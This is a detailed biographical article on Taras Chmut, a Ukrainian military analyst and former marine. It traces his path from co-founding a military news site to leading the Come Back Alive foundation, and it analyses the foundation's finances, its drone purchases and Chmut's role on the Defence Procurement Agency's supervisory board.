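# Taras Chmut: from military analyst to head of Come Back Alive

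## Early career: a military news site, the marines and defence analysis, 2008–2020

Taras Chmut (born 1991) is a Ukrainian military analyst and former marine who has led Come Back Alive since November 2020. The foundation, which dates from 2014, collects money from the public and large donors, buys equipment and weapons for Ukraine's armed forces, and trains soldiers. Chmut also chairs the board of the organisation that owns Militarnyi, a military news site, and sits on the supervisory board of the Defence Procurement Agency, the state enterprise that buys weapons and supplies for the armed forces. He therefore has roles on both the private and the state side of military supply, and he also comments on the war in public. He came to these roles through a hobby website, about two and a half years as a marine and a job as an analyst, and at every stage he complained about how the army was run.

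### The war in the Donbas and the volunteers

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, and that spring fighting began in the Donbas, the industrial area of eastern Ukraine that includes the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. The fighting was heaviest in 2014 and 2015. After that the front barely moved, though it stayed deadly, until Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Chmut did most of his military service between the heavy fighting of 2014–2015 and the full-scale invasion.

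Hunter (2018), in *Crowdsourced War*, a study of the volunteer battalions formed in those years, called the army that met the attack of 2014 an ineffective force. Some civilians joined these battalions to fight, while others raised money and bought supplies. Their purchases give a fair idea of what the army lacked. People's Project, a crowdfunding site, collected money for a marine battalion's inflatable field hospital, five diesel heaters, a generator and two torches. For its *First People's Sniper* (2015), 1,041 people gave 664,328 hryvnias (about $27,800 then) to equip snipers who, according to the organisers, had no modern equipment except their rifles.

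Some observers hoped that the volunteers would change the army as well as supply it. In *Heroes or Villains?*, published weeks after Ukrainian troops retreated in disorder from the town of Debaltseve, Puglisi (2015) thought the volunteer battalions had motivation that could revive unreformed military institutions and keep them in check. Puglisi was writing about armed units, whose discipline and loyalty were then sharply debated. But the idea of outsiders monitoring the army fits Chmut's later work rather well.

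### The Ukrainian Military Portal

Chmut took an interest in military matters at school, and in 2008 started the Ukrainian Military Portal with the journalist Oleksandr Arhat (also spelled Argat). Ukranews' *Taras Chmut* counts the portal among the first Ukrainian sites to specialise in security and defence, and says Chmut was 16 at the time. The founders' own chronology, in Militarnyi's *About us*, says the project began as a social-media group on 14 October 2008. Chmut was born on 13 October 1991, and so had turned 17 the day before. The discrepancy is small, but such inconsistencies are typical of the dates in Chmut's biography.

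The first article on the website itself appeared on 20 February 2009, and a community grew up around its forum. In May 2014, during the fighting in the east, the team became a volunteer supply group called "Military Aid". In February 2017 it set up a non-profit organisation, the Ukrainian Military Center, to give the project a legal form. Television programmes on two Ukrainian channels followed in 2018, a podcast in 2019 and an English edition in 2021. Ukranews says the portal changed its name to "Ukrainian Military Center", but that is the name of the organisation that owns it. The site is called Militarnyi, although its old name, Ukrainian Military Portal, still appears in one job title on its staff list.

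The site's current list gives Mykhailo Lyuksikov, another former marine, as chief editor, and Chmut as co-founder and chair of the owning organisation's board. Chmut seems to have been chief editor earlier, since Kyiv Post's *Unrest in ranks as battle hardened soldiers leave army* (2018) introduced him with that title. The evidence is thin because it comes from only one newspaper, but it is consistent with the current list if Lyuksikov took over later.

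Militarnyi's reliability depends on the subject. Its stated mission is to support the strengthening of Ukraine's defence through information and other public means, so it is as much an advocacy outlet as a news one. Its team includes serving soldiers and special services employees who stay anonymous, which presumably improves its access but makes it less independent. Chmut is the site's chairman, so its coverage of him is coverage of one of its own, and the founding story above is also the founders' own account.

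### Marine, 2015–2017

Before the war Chmut also coordinated Opora's work in the Zhytomyr region, west of Kyiv. Opora is a civic organisation that campaigns for transparency. He studied flight and navigation equipment at the National Aviation University and finished a master's in avionics (aircraft electronics) in 2015.

At least one recent profile gives a quite different account of Chmut's youth. *Тарас Чмут* (Мозговий, 2026) lists his birthplace as Korosten, another town in the same region as Korostyshiv, and describes him entering the naval academy in Sevastopol in 2008 and leaving Crimea with other Ukrainian cadets after the Russian occupation. This is hard to believe, because Ukranews names the institute, the course and the year of his degree. A naval academy graduate would also normally have entered the service as an officer, but Chmut entered as a rifleman.

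Chmut voluntarily signed a contract to serve in the 501st Separate Naval Infantry Battalion, a marine unit. Ukraine was calling people up in waves in 2014 and 2015. A local outlet, Zhytomyr First, reported his enlistment on 3 July 2015 under a headline emphasising that he had not waited for call-up papers.

Chmut, a contract soldier who had asked to fight, continued to raise money for equipment the army had failed to supply. One fundraising effort went towards modernising the battalion's SVD sniper rifles, a Soviet design from the late 1950s and early 1960s, and buying other equipment for the snipers. He also kept writing publicly about problems in the armed forces, which displeased the commanders. In September 2015 they moved him out of the Donbas and into a staff job in Mykolaiv, a southern city far from the front. The order of events suggests a penalty, but the public account is Chmut's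 own. He discussed his volunteering and the conflict with the command in an interview published at the end of that month by Zhytomyr.info, a news site in his home region. The quarrel was still fresh, and the commanders may well have explained the transfer differently.

Chmut protested, and in May 2016 he got a transfer to the 137th Marine Battalion in Odesa. He spent the next few months training, much of it with foreigners. British instructors taught military theory, and Americans taught the use of drones. That summer he took part in Sea Breeze 2016, a multinational exercise, and then went to Lithuania for a NATO course for instructors.

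After Lithuania, Chmut returned to the Donbas, but accounts of his service there differ. Ukranews reports a single stretch in the combat zone, from October 2016 to June 2017. Another version, which goes back to Stanislav Kozliuk's 2018 profile of Chmut in *The Ukrainian Week*, has two tours, one in October 2016 and one in June 2017. Since both versions use the same two months, somebody has probably mistaken the start and end of one stretch for two separate trips, or two trips for the start and end of one stretch. A single stretch of eight or nine months would be a little longer than usual, since army units at the end of the decade typically spent six or seven months of the year in the zone. The accounts differ less on where Chmut fought, which was near Shyrokyne and Pavlopil, two villages in the Mariupol sector at the southern end of the front.

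By the end Chmut was running the battalion's reconnaissance platoon. Ukranews calls him its commander, while Militarnyi more carefully says "acting commander". He was a sergeant when he was discharged in 2017 and remained one in the reserve. Lieutenants ordinarily command platoons, which may be why some write-ups call him an officer. Sergeants held such posts often enough in Ukraine that, three years later, the foundation's analysts treated the practice as a symptom of a disordered career system.

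### The analysts at Come Back Alive

After the marines, Chmut went back to the portal and then joined Come Back Alive. The move is usually dated to the end of 2017, with Chmut starting as an analyst. That leaves little time for the return to the portal, because Chmut had enlisted by early July 2015 and, according to Ukranews, served about two and a half years, and so would have left the marines at about the same time. Ukranews does not date the move, but it credits Chmut with co-founding the foundation's analytical department and says Chmut became the department's head only in 2020. These claims could all be true if Chmut helped start the department in late 2017 or soon after and took charge of it a little over two years later. In the summer of 2018, Kyiv Post still introduced Chmut as a former marine and an editor, and did not mention the foundation.

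A dispute about people leaving the army prompted that article. In 2016 the command had turned from compulsory mobilisation towards a professional army of contract soldiers, but the supply of volunteers was shrinking. About 68,000 people signed up in 2016, 36,700 in 2017 and 17,000 in the first seven months of 2018. More than 11,000 contract soldiers and officers with combat experience left in the first half of 2018, and the defence minister, Stepan Poltorak, expected another 18,000 to leave by the end of the year. His remedy was higher pay, at a cost of about 4.5 billion hryvnias.

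Chmut replied on Facebook that the ministry's manpower policy "has failed". Pilots, technicians, sergeants and sailors with ten years on ships were leaving, Chmut wrote, and the ministry had made the most banal response possible by asking for money. The tone was rough, but the General Staff's own figures supported the criticism. In its poll of 989 service members, 43 per cent objected to long and exhausting deployments and 42 per cent to poor social provision such as housing, compared with 36 per cent who objected to low pay.

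Chmut's new colleagues studied the same question. Come Back Alive's *Top Materials* lists their study, "Why are servicemen leaving the Armed Forces?", under 1 March 2020. The Ukrainian text, Повернись живим (2021), which gives the foundation's Ukrainian name as its author, shows what the department did in these years. The analysts first interviewed more than 80 service members about what put them off signing another contract, and sorted the answers into nine factors. They then surveyed 2,065 people anonymously in December 2019 and January 2020, including 985 soldiers, 627 sergeants and 397 junior officers. All of them were on contract in infantry brigades of the land forces. The study was part of a programme for Ukrainian think tanks that the International Renaissance Foundation ran with another body of the Open Society network, using money from the Swedish embassy.

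The nine factors were housing, time off, paperwork, training and promotion, how the army as an institution treats people, pay, the quality of commanders, the type of combat, and the people one serves with. A soldier renting in Kyiv got 3,800 hryvnias a month towards a one-room flat that cost 10,210 on average. Units spent six or seven months a year in the combat zone and another two or three on training grounds, which left two or three months at base. A platoon commander at the front had to maintain 13 registers, charts and tables, and commanders could spend up to 90 per cent of their working time on paperwork. The analysts found that a major commanding a battalion earned about 22,000 hryvnias a month, less than the 23,000 earned by a driver with more than 25 years' service, which left little incentive to take on responsibility.

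Like Chmut in 2018, they did not recommend making money the main incentive. They argued that above a certain level of pay, people value their time more than a further rise. They wanted pay tied to the value of each post and to civilian wages, help with mortgages instead of free flats that most soldiers never expected to receive, fewer registers and briefings, and leadership training for commanders at every level. They wanted the cheap, quick changes made first so that soldiers would notice an improvement.

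A much harsher proposal was to dismiss "problem" soldiers, whom the analysts distinguished, roughly by their own admission, from "motivated" ones. They reasoned that drinkers and idlers drive good people out, and accepted that headcount would fall. This was a lot to ask of the army, since Kyiv Post had reported that no combat formation in the Donbas had ever had more than half of its full complement. The analysts argued in the study that recruiting offices under pressure to meet quotas were filling posts with people who could not do the job, so part of the army's strength existed only on paper. That is plausible, but Come Back Alive has no estimate of how many "problem" soldiers there were, which makes it difficult to say whether the army could have managed without them.

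There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. Its best-known figure, that 65 per cent of soldiers left after their first contract, has no cited source. The questionnaire went to people still serving, so it recorded what annoyed those who had stayed, which may not be what made others leave. One regional command ordered a unit to survey 133 of its own people and send the forms up the chain, although the General Staff had told commands to help the foundation's analysts with the survey. The analysts gave this as an example of orders going wrong on the way down. It also raises doubts about the data, because soldiers are unlikely to be frank about bad commanders on a form that goes to headquarters, and the analysts did not explain what happened to those forms.

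It is uncertain how much Chmut contributed to the work. The acknowledgements name many people but not him, though a department does not usually thank its own staff. They do show how much the foundation's standing with the army had improved. They begin with the commander-in-chief, Ruslan Khomchak, followed by Oleksandr Syrskyi, who then commanded the land forces. In 2015 commanders had sent a marine away from the front after public criticism, but less than five years later the army's leaders were helping the foundation that employed him to collect soldiers' complaints. The military received the full data and the public only general results, which kept the most sensitive complaints out of print. The department still existed in April 2026, when its head was Anton Muraveinyk, whom the public broadcaster interviewed for Suspilne's *A brigade of 3,000 troops might have under 150 on the front* (2026).

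Around 77,000 contract soldiers resigned between 2018 and 2020, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *While Zelenskyy Promises Peace, Ukraine's Army Faces Serious Challenges*. Yet when Iryna Levytska interviewed Chmut for Gazeta.ua in July 2020, the headline said that the army was ready for war and that this was the most important gain since 2014. Chmut need not have changed his mind. The comparison was with 2014, when strangers on the internet were buying torches for marines, and an army can improve a great deal on that and still lose too many of the people it has trained. Four months after the interview, on 24 November 2020, Chmut became the foundation's director.

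## How Come Back Alive grew under Chmut, 2020–2026

Vitaliy Deynega, an IT specialist from Kyiv, started Come Back Alive in May 2014 and registered it in 2015. Deynega gave up day-to-day management in 2020. Oksana Koliada, a former minister for veterans, took over that spring but soon left, and Chmut followed in November. At least one account dates Chmut's appointment a year later, which must be a mistake, because Chmut signed the foreword to the foundation's report for 2020. Deynega stayed on for a time as chair of a new supervisory board, which could replace the director or close the foundation.

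Chmut took over a small organisation. According to Come Back Alive's *annual report 2019–2020* (2023), it had a team of 20, including Chmut, and collected about 15.3 million hryvnias for the army in 2020 (roughly $570,000 then). It lent more than 950 thermal imagers to units at the front and trained sappers, snipers and grenade-launcher crews. It had also begun to install its own surveillance system, a camera on a mast that cost 95,000 hryvnias and let soldiers watch the other side from cover. The foundation credited the cameras with the absence of sniper casualties in the areas that had them, compared with 18 deaths along the whole front in the half-year before the first one arrived. Because the two figures cover different areas, the comparison can't show how many lives the cameras saved.

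Chmut ran the foundation for only one full year before the full-scale invasion, 2021, so that year is the best guide to what the new management achieved without a national emergency. Income rose by 25 per cent, to $745,086, according to Come Back Alive's *Report 2021* (2023). The foundation installed the 45 extra surveillance systems it had planned, trained 1,300 service members and began teaching drone pilots. It also set up a fundraising department, which won back lapsed sponsors. In its previous report, the foundation had presented low salaries almost as a virtue because they reassured donors, but it now argued that a growing organisation had to offer competitive wages and looked for sponsors to cover them.

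### From a request to a delivery

A purchase normally begins with a request from a military unit. Logisticians and instructors in the foundation's military department talk to the commander and draw up a list of needs. Before buying anything, they check that the unit really needs the item, find out its price and ask why the state can't supply it. The last check is important because buying what the ministry was about to buy anyway would only save the ministry money. The staff then compare offers from several suppliers on price and quality, buy the goods and deliver them.

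Until 2022 the foundation lent out most of its equipment. It engraved a serial number on each device, collected the devices when a brigade left the front, repaired them and issued them to the next brigade. That suited a war in which units rotated on a schedule. Since 24 February 2022 the receiving unit has entered the equipment on its own books, and the foundation no longer expects it back.

The foundation publishes tables of its donations, purchases and prices on its website. The law did not require this when it started. It keeps money for the army and money for salaries and rent in separate accounts. In 2020 it also made a point of raising money for its general work rather than for particular projects, which left its staff free to decide what to buy and for whom.

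Darka Dzhala, an employee of the company LUN, used the tables to analyse the foundation's finances for 2022 up to 27 December, and Mezha published the results. Dzhala found income of 5.65 billion hryvnias, spending of about 4 billion and 1.6 billion still in the accounts. Drones took the largest share of the spending, 35 per cent, followed by vehicles at 20 per cent and communications at 14 per cent. Replying to Dzhala's post, Chmut promised "much more convenient and accurate reporting" after the New Year holidays.

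In the same year, the foundation faced an accusation that someone had stolen 70 per cent of its money. The claim came from a garbled version of a remark in which Chmut compared alleged losses in the Ministry of Defence's purchasing with the size of the foundation's budget. Theft on that scale is inconsistent with Dzhala's totals, in which spending and the remaining balance account for nearly all the income. But the totals come from the foundation's own records, so they can't rule out overpriced purchases or goods that went missing after delivery.

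The foundation has added more formal controls since then. Come Back Alive's *Anti-Corruption Activities* describes a compliance service that assesses risks, investigates complaints and accepts anonymous reports. In 2025 the certification company Bureau Veritas audited the foundation against ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. The standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, so passing does not replace a financial audit.

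### Income before and after the invasion

Donations to the foundation rose sharply within days of the invasion. By Dzhala's count, it received 6.6 million hryvnias in January 2022 and 1.1 billion in February, including 950 million between 24 and 28 February. On 27 February alone it received 351 million, nearly twice the 192.2 million that Interfax-Ukraine's *Come Back Alive Foundation plans to surpass record UAH 31 bln* reports for all the years before 2022.

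Come Back Alive received 5.7 billion hryvnias in 1.7 million donations in 2022, according to Babel, which cited the foundation's report. Individuals made up 68 per cent of the donors. The later figures come from different sources. UNN published totals for the largest funds using data from Opendatabot, a service that compiles public records, and Chmut gave Interfax-Ukraine the figure for 2025.

| Year | Income in hryvnias | Basis |
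|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15.3 million | Annual report, Come Back Alive |
| 2021 | about 19.5 million | Open data in Mezha; the annual report has $745,086 |
| 2022 | 5.7 billion | Foundation's report, through Babel |
| 2023 | at most about 4.9 billion | Three-year total in UNN, less 2022 and 2024 |
| 2024 | 4.4 billion | Opendatabot, through UNN |
| 2025 | more than 31 billion | Chmut, to Interfax-Ukraine |
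| 2026 | no total yet | Target: $1 billion from abroad, plus 400 million hryvnias a month |

The 2023 figure is what remains of the three-year total of 15 billion after subtracting the other two years. It could be too high, because that total may include the first weeks of 2025.

Several other published figures should be treated with caution. The foundation raised over $100 million between May 2014 and June 2022, but less than a tenth of that came before the invasion. Militarnyi's *Come Back Alive Foundation raised more than UAH 7 billion* gives a total of over 7 billion hryvnias from 2.2 million donations since the invasion. That total is sometimes dated to August 2023, but at the late 2022 rate of about 300 million a month, the foundation would have passed 7 billion in spring 2023. Interfax-Ukraine reported growth of 658 per cent for 2025, but a rise from 4.4 billion to 31 billion is about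 605 per cent. Bukvy's *The Largest Donors to the Armed Forces of Ukraine* gives a total of "over UAH 42 billion" since 2014, which is about 4 billion less than the sum of the individual years.

Very little of the 2022 jump in income was Chmut's doing, at least at first. Income rose by a quarter in his first full year and nearly 290-fold in the next, an increase too large for anyone's management to explain. Other funds also did well. Between 2022 and 2024 Come Back Alive raised about 15 billion hryvnias, the foundation of the television presenter Serhiy Prytula raised 8.5 billion, and United24, the state's fundraising platform, raised 70 billion. Large sums never passed through a big fund's bank account. *143 млрд грн донатов с 2022 года* (Ткачук, 2026) reported that Ukrainians had given 143 billion hryvnias since 2022 through "jars", collection accounts that anyone can open in the monobank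 app, with Come Back Alive among the leading collectors.

Still, when people were choosing where to send money in February 2022, Come Back Alive had almost eight years of published accounts and the largest page on Ukrainian Facebook. Both owed a great deal to Deynega. Chmut contributed more to how the foundation used the money and to keeping donations coming after the first shock. For example, Euromaidan Press (2023) reported that in 2023 the foundation raised $9 million in three months to give each of the 31 brigades of the territorial defence (units made up largely of local volunteers and reservists) the same package of six 120-mm mortars and the vehicles, radios, night-vision devices, small drones and tablets needed to use them well. The petrol station chain OKKO gave the last $1.5 million. The charity was now equipping a whole branch of the army to a common pattern, whereas volunteers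 nine years earlier had mostly bought whatever a unit was missing.

### The weapons permit and the Bayraktars

In 2022 Come Back Alive became the first Ukrainian charity with a permit to buy military and dual-use goods, including lethal weapons. Before that, a charity could not have bought those mortars. The permit also let it deal directly with manufacturers. Foreign export rules remained an obstacle, and Chmut raised them in Washington that December.

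The most famous purchase was a Bayraktar TB2 system, a set of three armed drones from the Turkish company Baykar with the equipment to control them. The foundation spent $16,502,450 on it in May 2022, nearly twice its total income from its founding through the end of 2021, which was about $8.7 million. The system was in Ukraine by late July. No Ukrainian charity had given the army anything like it before. In August, Chmut signed a partnership memorandum with Baykar's chief executive, Haluk Bayraktar.

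It is harder to say whether the system was good value. Bukvy's *The Largest Donors to the Ukrainian Armed Forces* recounts that Prytula's foundation ran its own Bayraktar campaign that summer and raised 600 million hryvnias in three days. Baykar then donated the drones, and the foundation spent the money on other things for the army. Chmut could hardly have counted on such a gift in May, but the two cases show how much publicity can affect the price of a weapon.

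Some accounts of Chmut's career also overstate the importance of the foundation's purchase of TB2 drones. They say he credited it with preserving Ukraine's independence early in the war. Their source is a July 2023 Defence Blog article whose headline cites a Ukrainian expert as saying that TB2s "saved the country". Ukraine's forces already had TB2s before the invasion and flew them in its first weeks, while the foundation's three arrived five months in. If Chmut meant the early weeks, he must have been talking about the army's own drones.

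### Nineteen billion hryvnias from one donor

Until 2025 the foundation relied mainly on donations from the public and from companies. The largest single payment in 2022 was $4 million from UkraineDAO, a group of cryptocurrency donors, and made up between 2 and 3 per cent of that year's income. In November 2025 Chmut announced a gift of 19 billion hryvnias (about $450 million) from an anonymous donor in a European country. The money was for weapons and equipment, FPV drones, aerial reconnaissance and logistics. Chmut called it the largest known donation to Ukraine's defence forces. That can only be true of gifts to charities, since allied governments have given far more in direct military aid.

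*Record donation* (Diachkina and Pylypiv, 2025) found three payments of more than 3.8 billion hryvnias each in the foundation's accounts between 23 and 28 October, 11.57 billion in all, marked as support under a grant agreement. The foundation confirmed that they came from a foreign grant. Neither the foundation nor the donor has publicly tied the payments to the 19 billion, but the timing fits, and five payments of that size would total about 19.3 billion. The remaining money could have arrived before the end of the year. The foundation had taken in 18.1 billion by 30 October and finished 2025 above 31 billion, so nearly 13 billion came in during the last two months.

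One donor supplied about 61 per cent of the 2025 income if all 19 billion counts towards that year, or about 37 per cent if only the October payments do.

The foundation had other grants too. In January 2026 Chmut told Interfax-Ukraine that it had about ten agreements with different countries, some small and some very large, and that more governments were approaching it because they talked to one another and saw that the arrangement worked. Excluding October and September, when it received a record 3 billion hryvnias, the foundation's income in 2025 averaged about 390 million a month. Ordinary giving of 400 million a month would come to 4.8 billion over the year, which suggests that grants supplied roughly 85 per cent of the total. This estimate is rough, but even with a large error, grants would still account for most of the money.

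Public giving, meanwhile, had stopped growing. Chmut described it as a plateau that took twice the effort to hold. This fits the wider figures in razomua.media's *2025*, which reported that transfers to monobank jars had declined and that the average donation had slipped from 413 hryvnias to 392. Foreign governments, however, gave more. The National Bank of Ukraine's special account for defence received nearly 97 billion hryvnias in 2025, up from nearly 16 billion in 2024, according to the bank's *In 2025, Over UAH 88 Billion Transferred for Needs of Defense*. The bank singled out donors in France, Denmark and Lithuania, according to Ukrinform's *Most donations to support Ukrainian forces in 2025 came from three countries*. The account grew sixfold and Come Back Alive sevenfold, so the foundation was again benefiting from a wider rise in funding that it had not caused.

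But the case for crediting Chmut is stronger here than in 2022. People will send money to a well-known charity in an emergency without much persuasion, while a government needs contracts, audits and someone accountable for the spending. Chmut said the grants came from three years of preparation that began in 2022. The foundation's share of the money received by the three largest funds rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to about 29 per cent in 2025, which is hard to explain by the general increase alone.

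The grants let the foundation place orders that it could never have financed from small donations, but they also take away some of the freedom it valued in 2020. Donors and the military agree in advance how the money will be spent. The foundation told Diachkina and Pylypiv that it could not use grants for current supplies or for campaigns already under way, so a nine-figure grant for drones cannot replace generators that a brigade has just lost. The foundation still depends on public donations for those needs. In September 2026, for example, it completed a campaign of 180 million hryvnias for the defence of Ukraine's ports, described in LB.ua's *Повернись живим зібрав 180 млн на захист портів. Чому це важливо* (2026). The money paid for equipment including interceptor drones, control stations, generators and vehicles.

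Overheads are a less obvious difficulty. Chmut says the foundation must quickly hire more people in procurement, logistics, law, communications and IT to spend the grants properly, but it deducts nothing from them for commission or administration, so someone else has to pay for those people. One per cent of 19 billion hryvnias would be 190 million, more than twelve times what the foundation raised for the army in 2020.

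The money could also stop. A fund backed by ten governments can lose a large part of its budget after one election, while a fund with over a million small donors is barely affected by the few it loses every day. Chmut seems well aware of this, and told Interfax-Ukraine that how fast and how well the foundation managed the money would "directly affect future years". The foundation has more at stake in 2026 because its target is a billion dollars from abroad, which is about 45 billion hryvnias at the mid-2026 rate and roughly nine times what it hoped to collect from everyone else.

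### The drone contracts of 2026

By the spring of 2026 the foundation had placed three orders with Ukrainian manufacturers for around 16,000 drones, worth 1.37 billion hryvnias before VAT, according to *Ukraine's biggest military charity signs US$30.9m deal for around 16,000 drones* (Levytska, 2026). Delivery was due by 15 June. Chmut said the foundation could once only dream of billion-hryvnia projects, and before that had not even dreamed of them. Militarnyi's *Record-Breaking Deal by Come Back Alive* gives Chmut's own, slightly higher count of 16,500 long-range FPV drones in three versions. That works out at about 83,000 hryvnias, or nearly $1,900, per drone.

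The record stood for two weeks. On 9 June Levytska (2026), in *Ukraine's biggest military charity secures US$42.7m drone deal for Ukrainian troops*, reported a contract for 1,920,625,406 hryvnias. The exact sum was known because Chmut had posted a photograph of the document on X, with the comment "Someone will be very unhappy." The foundation had made its name by showing the public what it bought and for how much, but beyond the total it would say only that the drones were Ukrainian-made and that it planned to carry out the contract within the year. It withheld the number and types of drones for security reasons, which is understandable in wartime but prevents outsiders from working out a price per drone, as they can for the May order. The foundation also did not disclose which donor's money paid for either purchase.

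These sums are huge for a charity but modest by the standards of the war. In the first half of 2026, the Defence Procurement Agency, whose supervisory board Chmut had rejoined in February, signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military*. The foundation's two record orders together came to about 1 per cent of that.

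## On the board overseeing state arms purchases, 2024–2026

The Defence Procurement Agency began work in 2022, buying weapons and ammunition, while a sister enterprise, the State Logistics Operator, bought the army's food, fuel and clothing. The two merged on 1 January 2026. The Anti-Corruption Action Centre, a Ukrainian campaign group, puts the combined agency's 2026 budget at about 2 trillion hryvnias (some $44 billion), roughly 65 times Come Back Alive's record income. According to 24 Канал's *На кону 2 триллиона* (2026), that budget is nearly twice what Ukraine spends on pensions.

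Kovalenko explains in *The Defense Procurement Agency, the Ministry of Defense and anti-corruption activists* that the General Staff, not the agency, draws up the list of what the army needs, to fit the budget. The agency then looks for the goods in warehouses, at factories or through importers. It pays 10 to 80 per cent in advance, with the larger advances going to factories that still have to make the goods. A late supplier owes a fine, and the agency has an overdue debt on its books.

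A five-member supervisory board sits above the agency's director. It oversees strategy, compliance with the law and the tasks set by the government, and it approves the largest contracts. In 2024 these were contracts over a billion hryvnias, which included practically all of them. The threshold rose to 16 billion in 2025, so the board presumably saw far fewer. Supervisory boards of Ukrainian state enterprises can also hire and fire the director, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Defense Minister Umerov dismisses top official who stood up to him*. A dispute over that power ended Chmut's first term.

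Three of the five members are independent, and a recruitment firm ran the first contest for their seats. The defence minister nominates the other two, who represent the state. Chmut has held a state seat both times. In 2024 the rules let state representatives vote at their own discretion, with a vague requirement that they do so "taking into account" the ministry's position.

### The vote on Maryna Bezrukova

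The government approved the board's members, including Chmut, on 11 October 2024, but the board didn't meet until 17 December. The ministry blamed the agency for failing to sign contracts with the members. The agency's director, Maryna Bezrukova, suspected the ministry of stalling. Chmut told the Kyiv Independent that the paperwork was tedious but not unusual.

The day before that meeting, the ministry changed the agency's charter so that it could replace the director without the board if national security was under threat. The ministry argued that a board can't always meet at a critical moment in a war. The board members replied that the change restricted their independence.

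Bezrukova had joined the agency from the energy company Ukrenergo in early 2024 to cut out middlemen. She said the share of contracts going through intermediaries fell from 82 to 12 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Defense Minister faces backlash over procurement leader firing*. The ministry's auditors found that importers had received 45 per cent of the contract value in the first half of 2024, and one importer 24 per cent. Both accounts could be right, because the agency signed many more direct contracts in the second half of the year.

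Bezrukova said her quarrel with the ministry began with an ammunition order. A deputy minister, Dmytro Klimenkov, pressed her to order 500,000 shells from a Ukrainian factory, although a ministry inspector had estimated its capacity at 300,000 to 350,000. The inspector then raised the estimate, and Bezrukova signed. When the factory fell behind that summer, Klimenkov asked her to extend the deadline and she refused. In the autumn, soldiers found that the same factory's 120-mm mortar rounds didn't work, and the authorities had to replace about 24,000 of them.

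The defence minister, Rustem Umerov, told the board on 2 December that he opposed renewing her contract, which expired at the end of January. The ministry complained of slow contracting and late deliveries, and said that the agency had spent only 29 per cent of its money for 2024 on new contracts that delivered weapons the same year. That figure alone makes the agency's record look worse than it was, because the agency had spent another 44 per cent on contracts due for delivery in 2025 and 21 per cent on contracts from 2023. About 5 per cent had gone on overdue contracts.

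The board wanted to keep Bezrukova for another year and bring in NATO's auditors. Lukasz Stolarski, one of the independent members, said the board would end her contract at once if the audit went badly. The ministry objected that the contracts were secret and an audit would take too long. Yuriy Dzhygyr, the board's chair and the other state representative, told Kovalenko the members feared that if they gave way on the director, the minister would next tell them which contracts to approve. Chmut's reasons are less well documented. On 20 January 2025, he wrote on Facebook that the state should be "purchasing what the army really needs, when it is needed, and at fair prices".

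One independent member, Patrick Auroy, resigned the same day without having attended a meeting. The agency announced on Facebook that the board had extended Bezrukova's contract, and the next day called the decision unanimous. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Official commentary on the leadership change at the Defence Procurement Agency*, Dzhygyr had not passed the ministry's objections on to every member, and the independent members changed their minds once the ministry wrote to them directly. On 23 January, Chmut and Dzhygyr voted to extend the contract, Stolarski and Kateryna Kuznetsova voted against, and Dzhygyr's casting vote broke the tie in favour of extension.

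The minister's own nominees defied him, while the independent members, who were supposed to protect the agency from the ministry, voted the way he wanted. But the independents weren't endorsing the minister's view of Bezrukova. They told Kovalenko that they didn't want to break the board's statute, and before the vote Kuznetsova had proposed asking the ministry for more time and starting an audit.

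Umerov recalled both state representatives on 24 January, when Chmut had sat on a working board for less than six weeks. In his statement, carried in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence minister refuses to extend contract* (2025), he complained that arms buying had become "an Amazon" in which any internet user could watch purchases in real time, and that the state's representatives had ignored the recommendations of the body they represented. Dzhygyr replied that the state's representatives differed from the independent members only in how they were appointed, and were free to vote as they saw fit.

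The recall also settled who controlled the agency. The board needed three members for a quorum and now had two, so the ministry declared it incapable of acting, took over its powers and dismissed Bezrukova on 31 January. The Anti-Corruption Action Centre countered that Auroy's resignation took effect only after two weeks, which would have left three members until 3 February. Even if the board did have only two members, the ministry had caused most of the shortage itself. The ministry's better argument was that it had signed Bezrukova's original contract, so any extension needed its consent. *Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency continues to work under current head* (Petrenko, 2025) reported the agency's position that only the board could extend or end the contract.

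President Zelenskyy sided with the minister on 2 February, but OSW's *Ukraine* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, called the ministry's moves inept attempts to gain control of the agency's spending. It also said Umerov might merge the two procurement agencies under the ministry. They merged eleven months later, although NATO's mission in Kyiv had advised waiting until the war ended.

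### The exchange with Vitaliy Shabunin

Chmut had meanwhile quarrelled with Vitaliy Shabunin, the head of the Anti-Corruption Action Centre (AntAC), who had recommended Bezrukova for the job. Shabunin's organisation said that Umerov had taken control of the agency and was dictating which contracts it signed and with whom. Chmut replied on X, "I don't comment on rumors and manipulations of the AntAC", according to UNN's *Defense Procurement Agency exposes AntAC on rumors and manipulations*. He added that defence procurement had produced scandals since at least 2008, and that the market was complex, closed and full of intrigue.

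The dispute also covered the government's transfer of 23 billion hryvnias from the agency to the State Border Guard Service on 29 November 2024 to buy ammunition. The ministry said the agency had more than 100 billion it couldn't spend by the end of the year, while the agency said most of that was already committed. Shabunin, quoted in *Explanation of MoD on purchase of ammo worth UAH 23 billion*, called the ministry's explanation "outright deception" and said the border guards were paying everything in advance and overpaying by at least €90 million. An arms-market source told Kovalenko that the Polish supplier was a well-known intermediary and scarce shells go to buyers who pay up front.

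The exact date of the exchange is uncertain. It must have come after the transfer of 29 November, and UNN describes Chmut as still on the board, which suggests December 2024 or January 2025. This is weak evidence, though, because UNN also wrongly calls him the board's chair. Ukranews reports that Shabunin made the claim after Chmut's accusation, but UNN's version, in which Chmut was answering the claim, makes more sense.

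If the exchange took place before the recall, Chmut soon looked too confident in dismissing the centre's warnings. Umerov removed two members over one vote, so he clearly expected to choose the director, though this doesn't prove that he was choosing suppliers. The centre then took the board's side and asked the National Anti-Corruption Bureau to investigate Umerov.

On 5 February 2025, twelve days after losing the seat, Chmut joined the supervisory board of the Kyiv Aviation Institute, which Ukranews lists as a state enterprise.

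### Return under Fedorov

A year later a new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked the government to put Chmut back on the board. Fedorov announced the appointment on 5 February 2026, according to *Taras Chmut Appointed to the Supervisory Board of the Defense Procurement Agency* (2026), from the armed forces' news agency, ArmyInform. Babel reported that Chmut was replacing Ivan Havryliuk, the first deputy defence minister. Fedorov therefore gave one of the ministry's two seats to Chmut, whom an earlier minister, Umerov, had removed for voting against the ministry.

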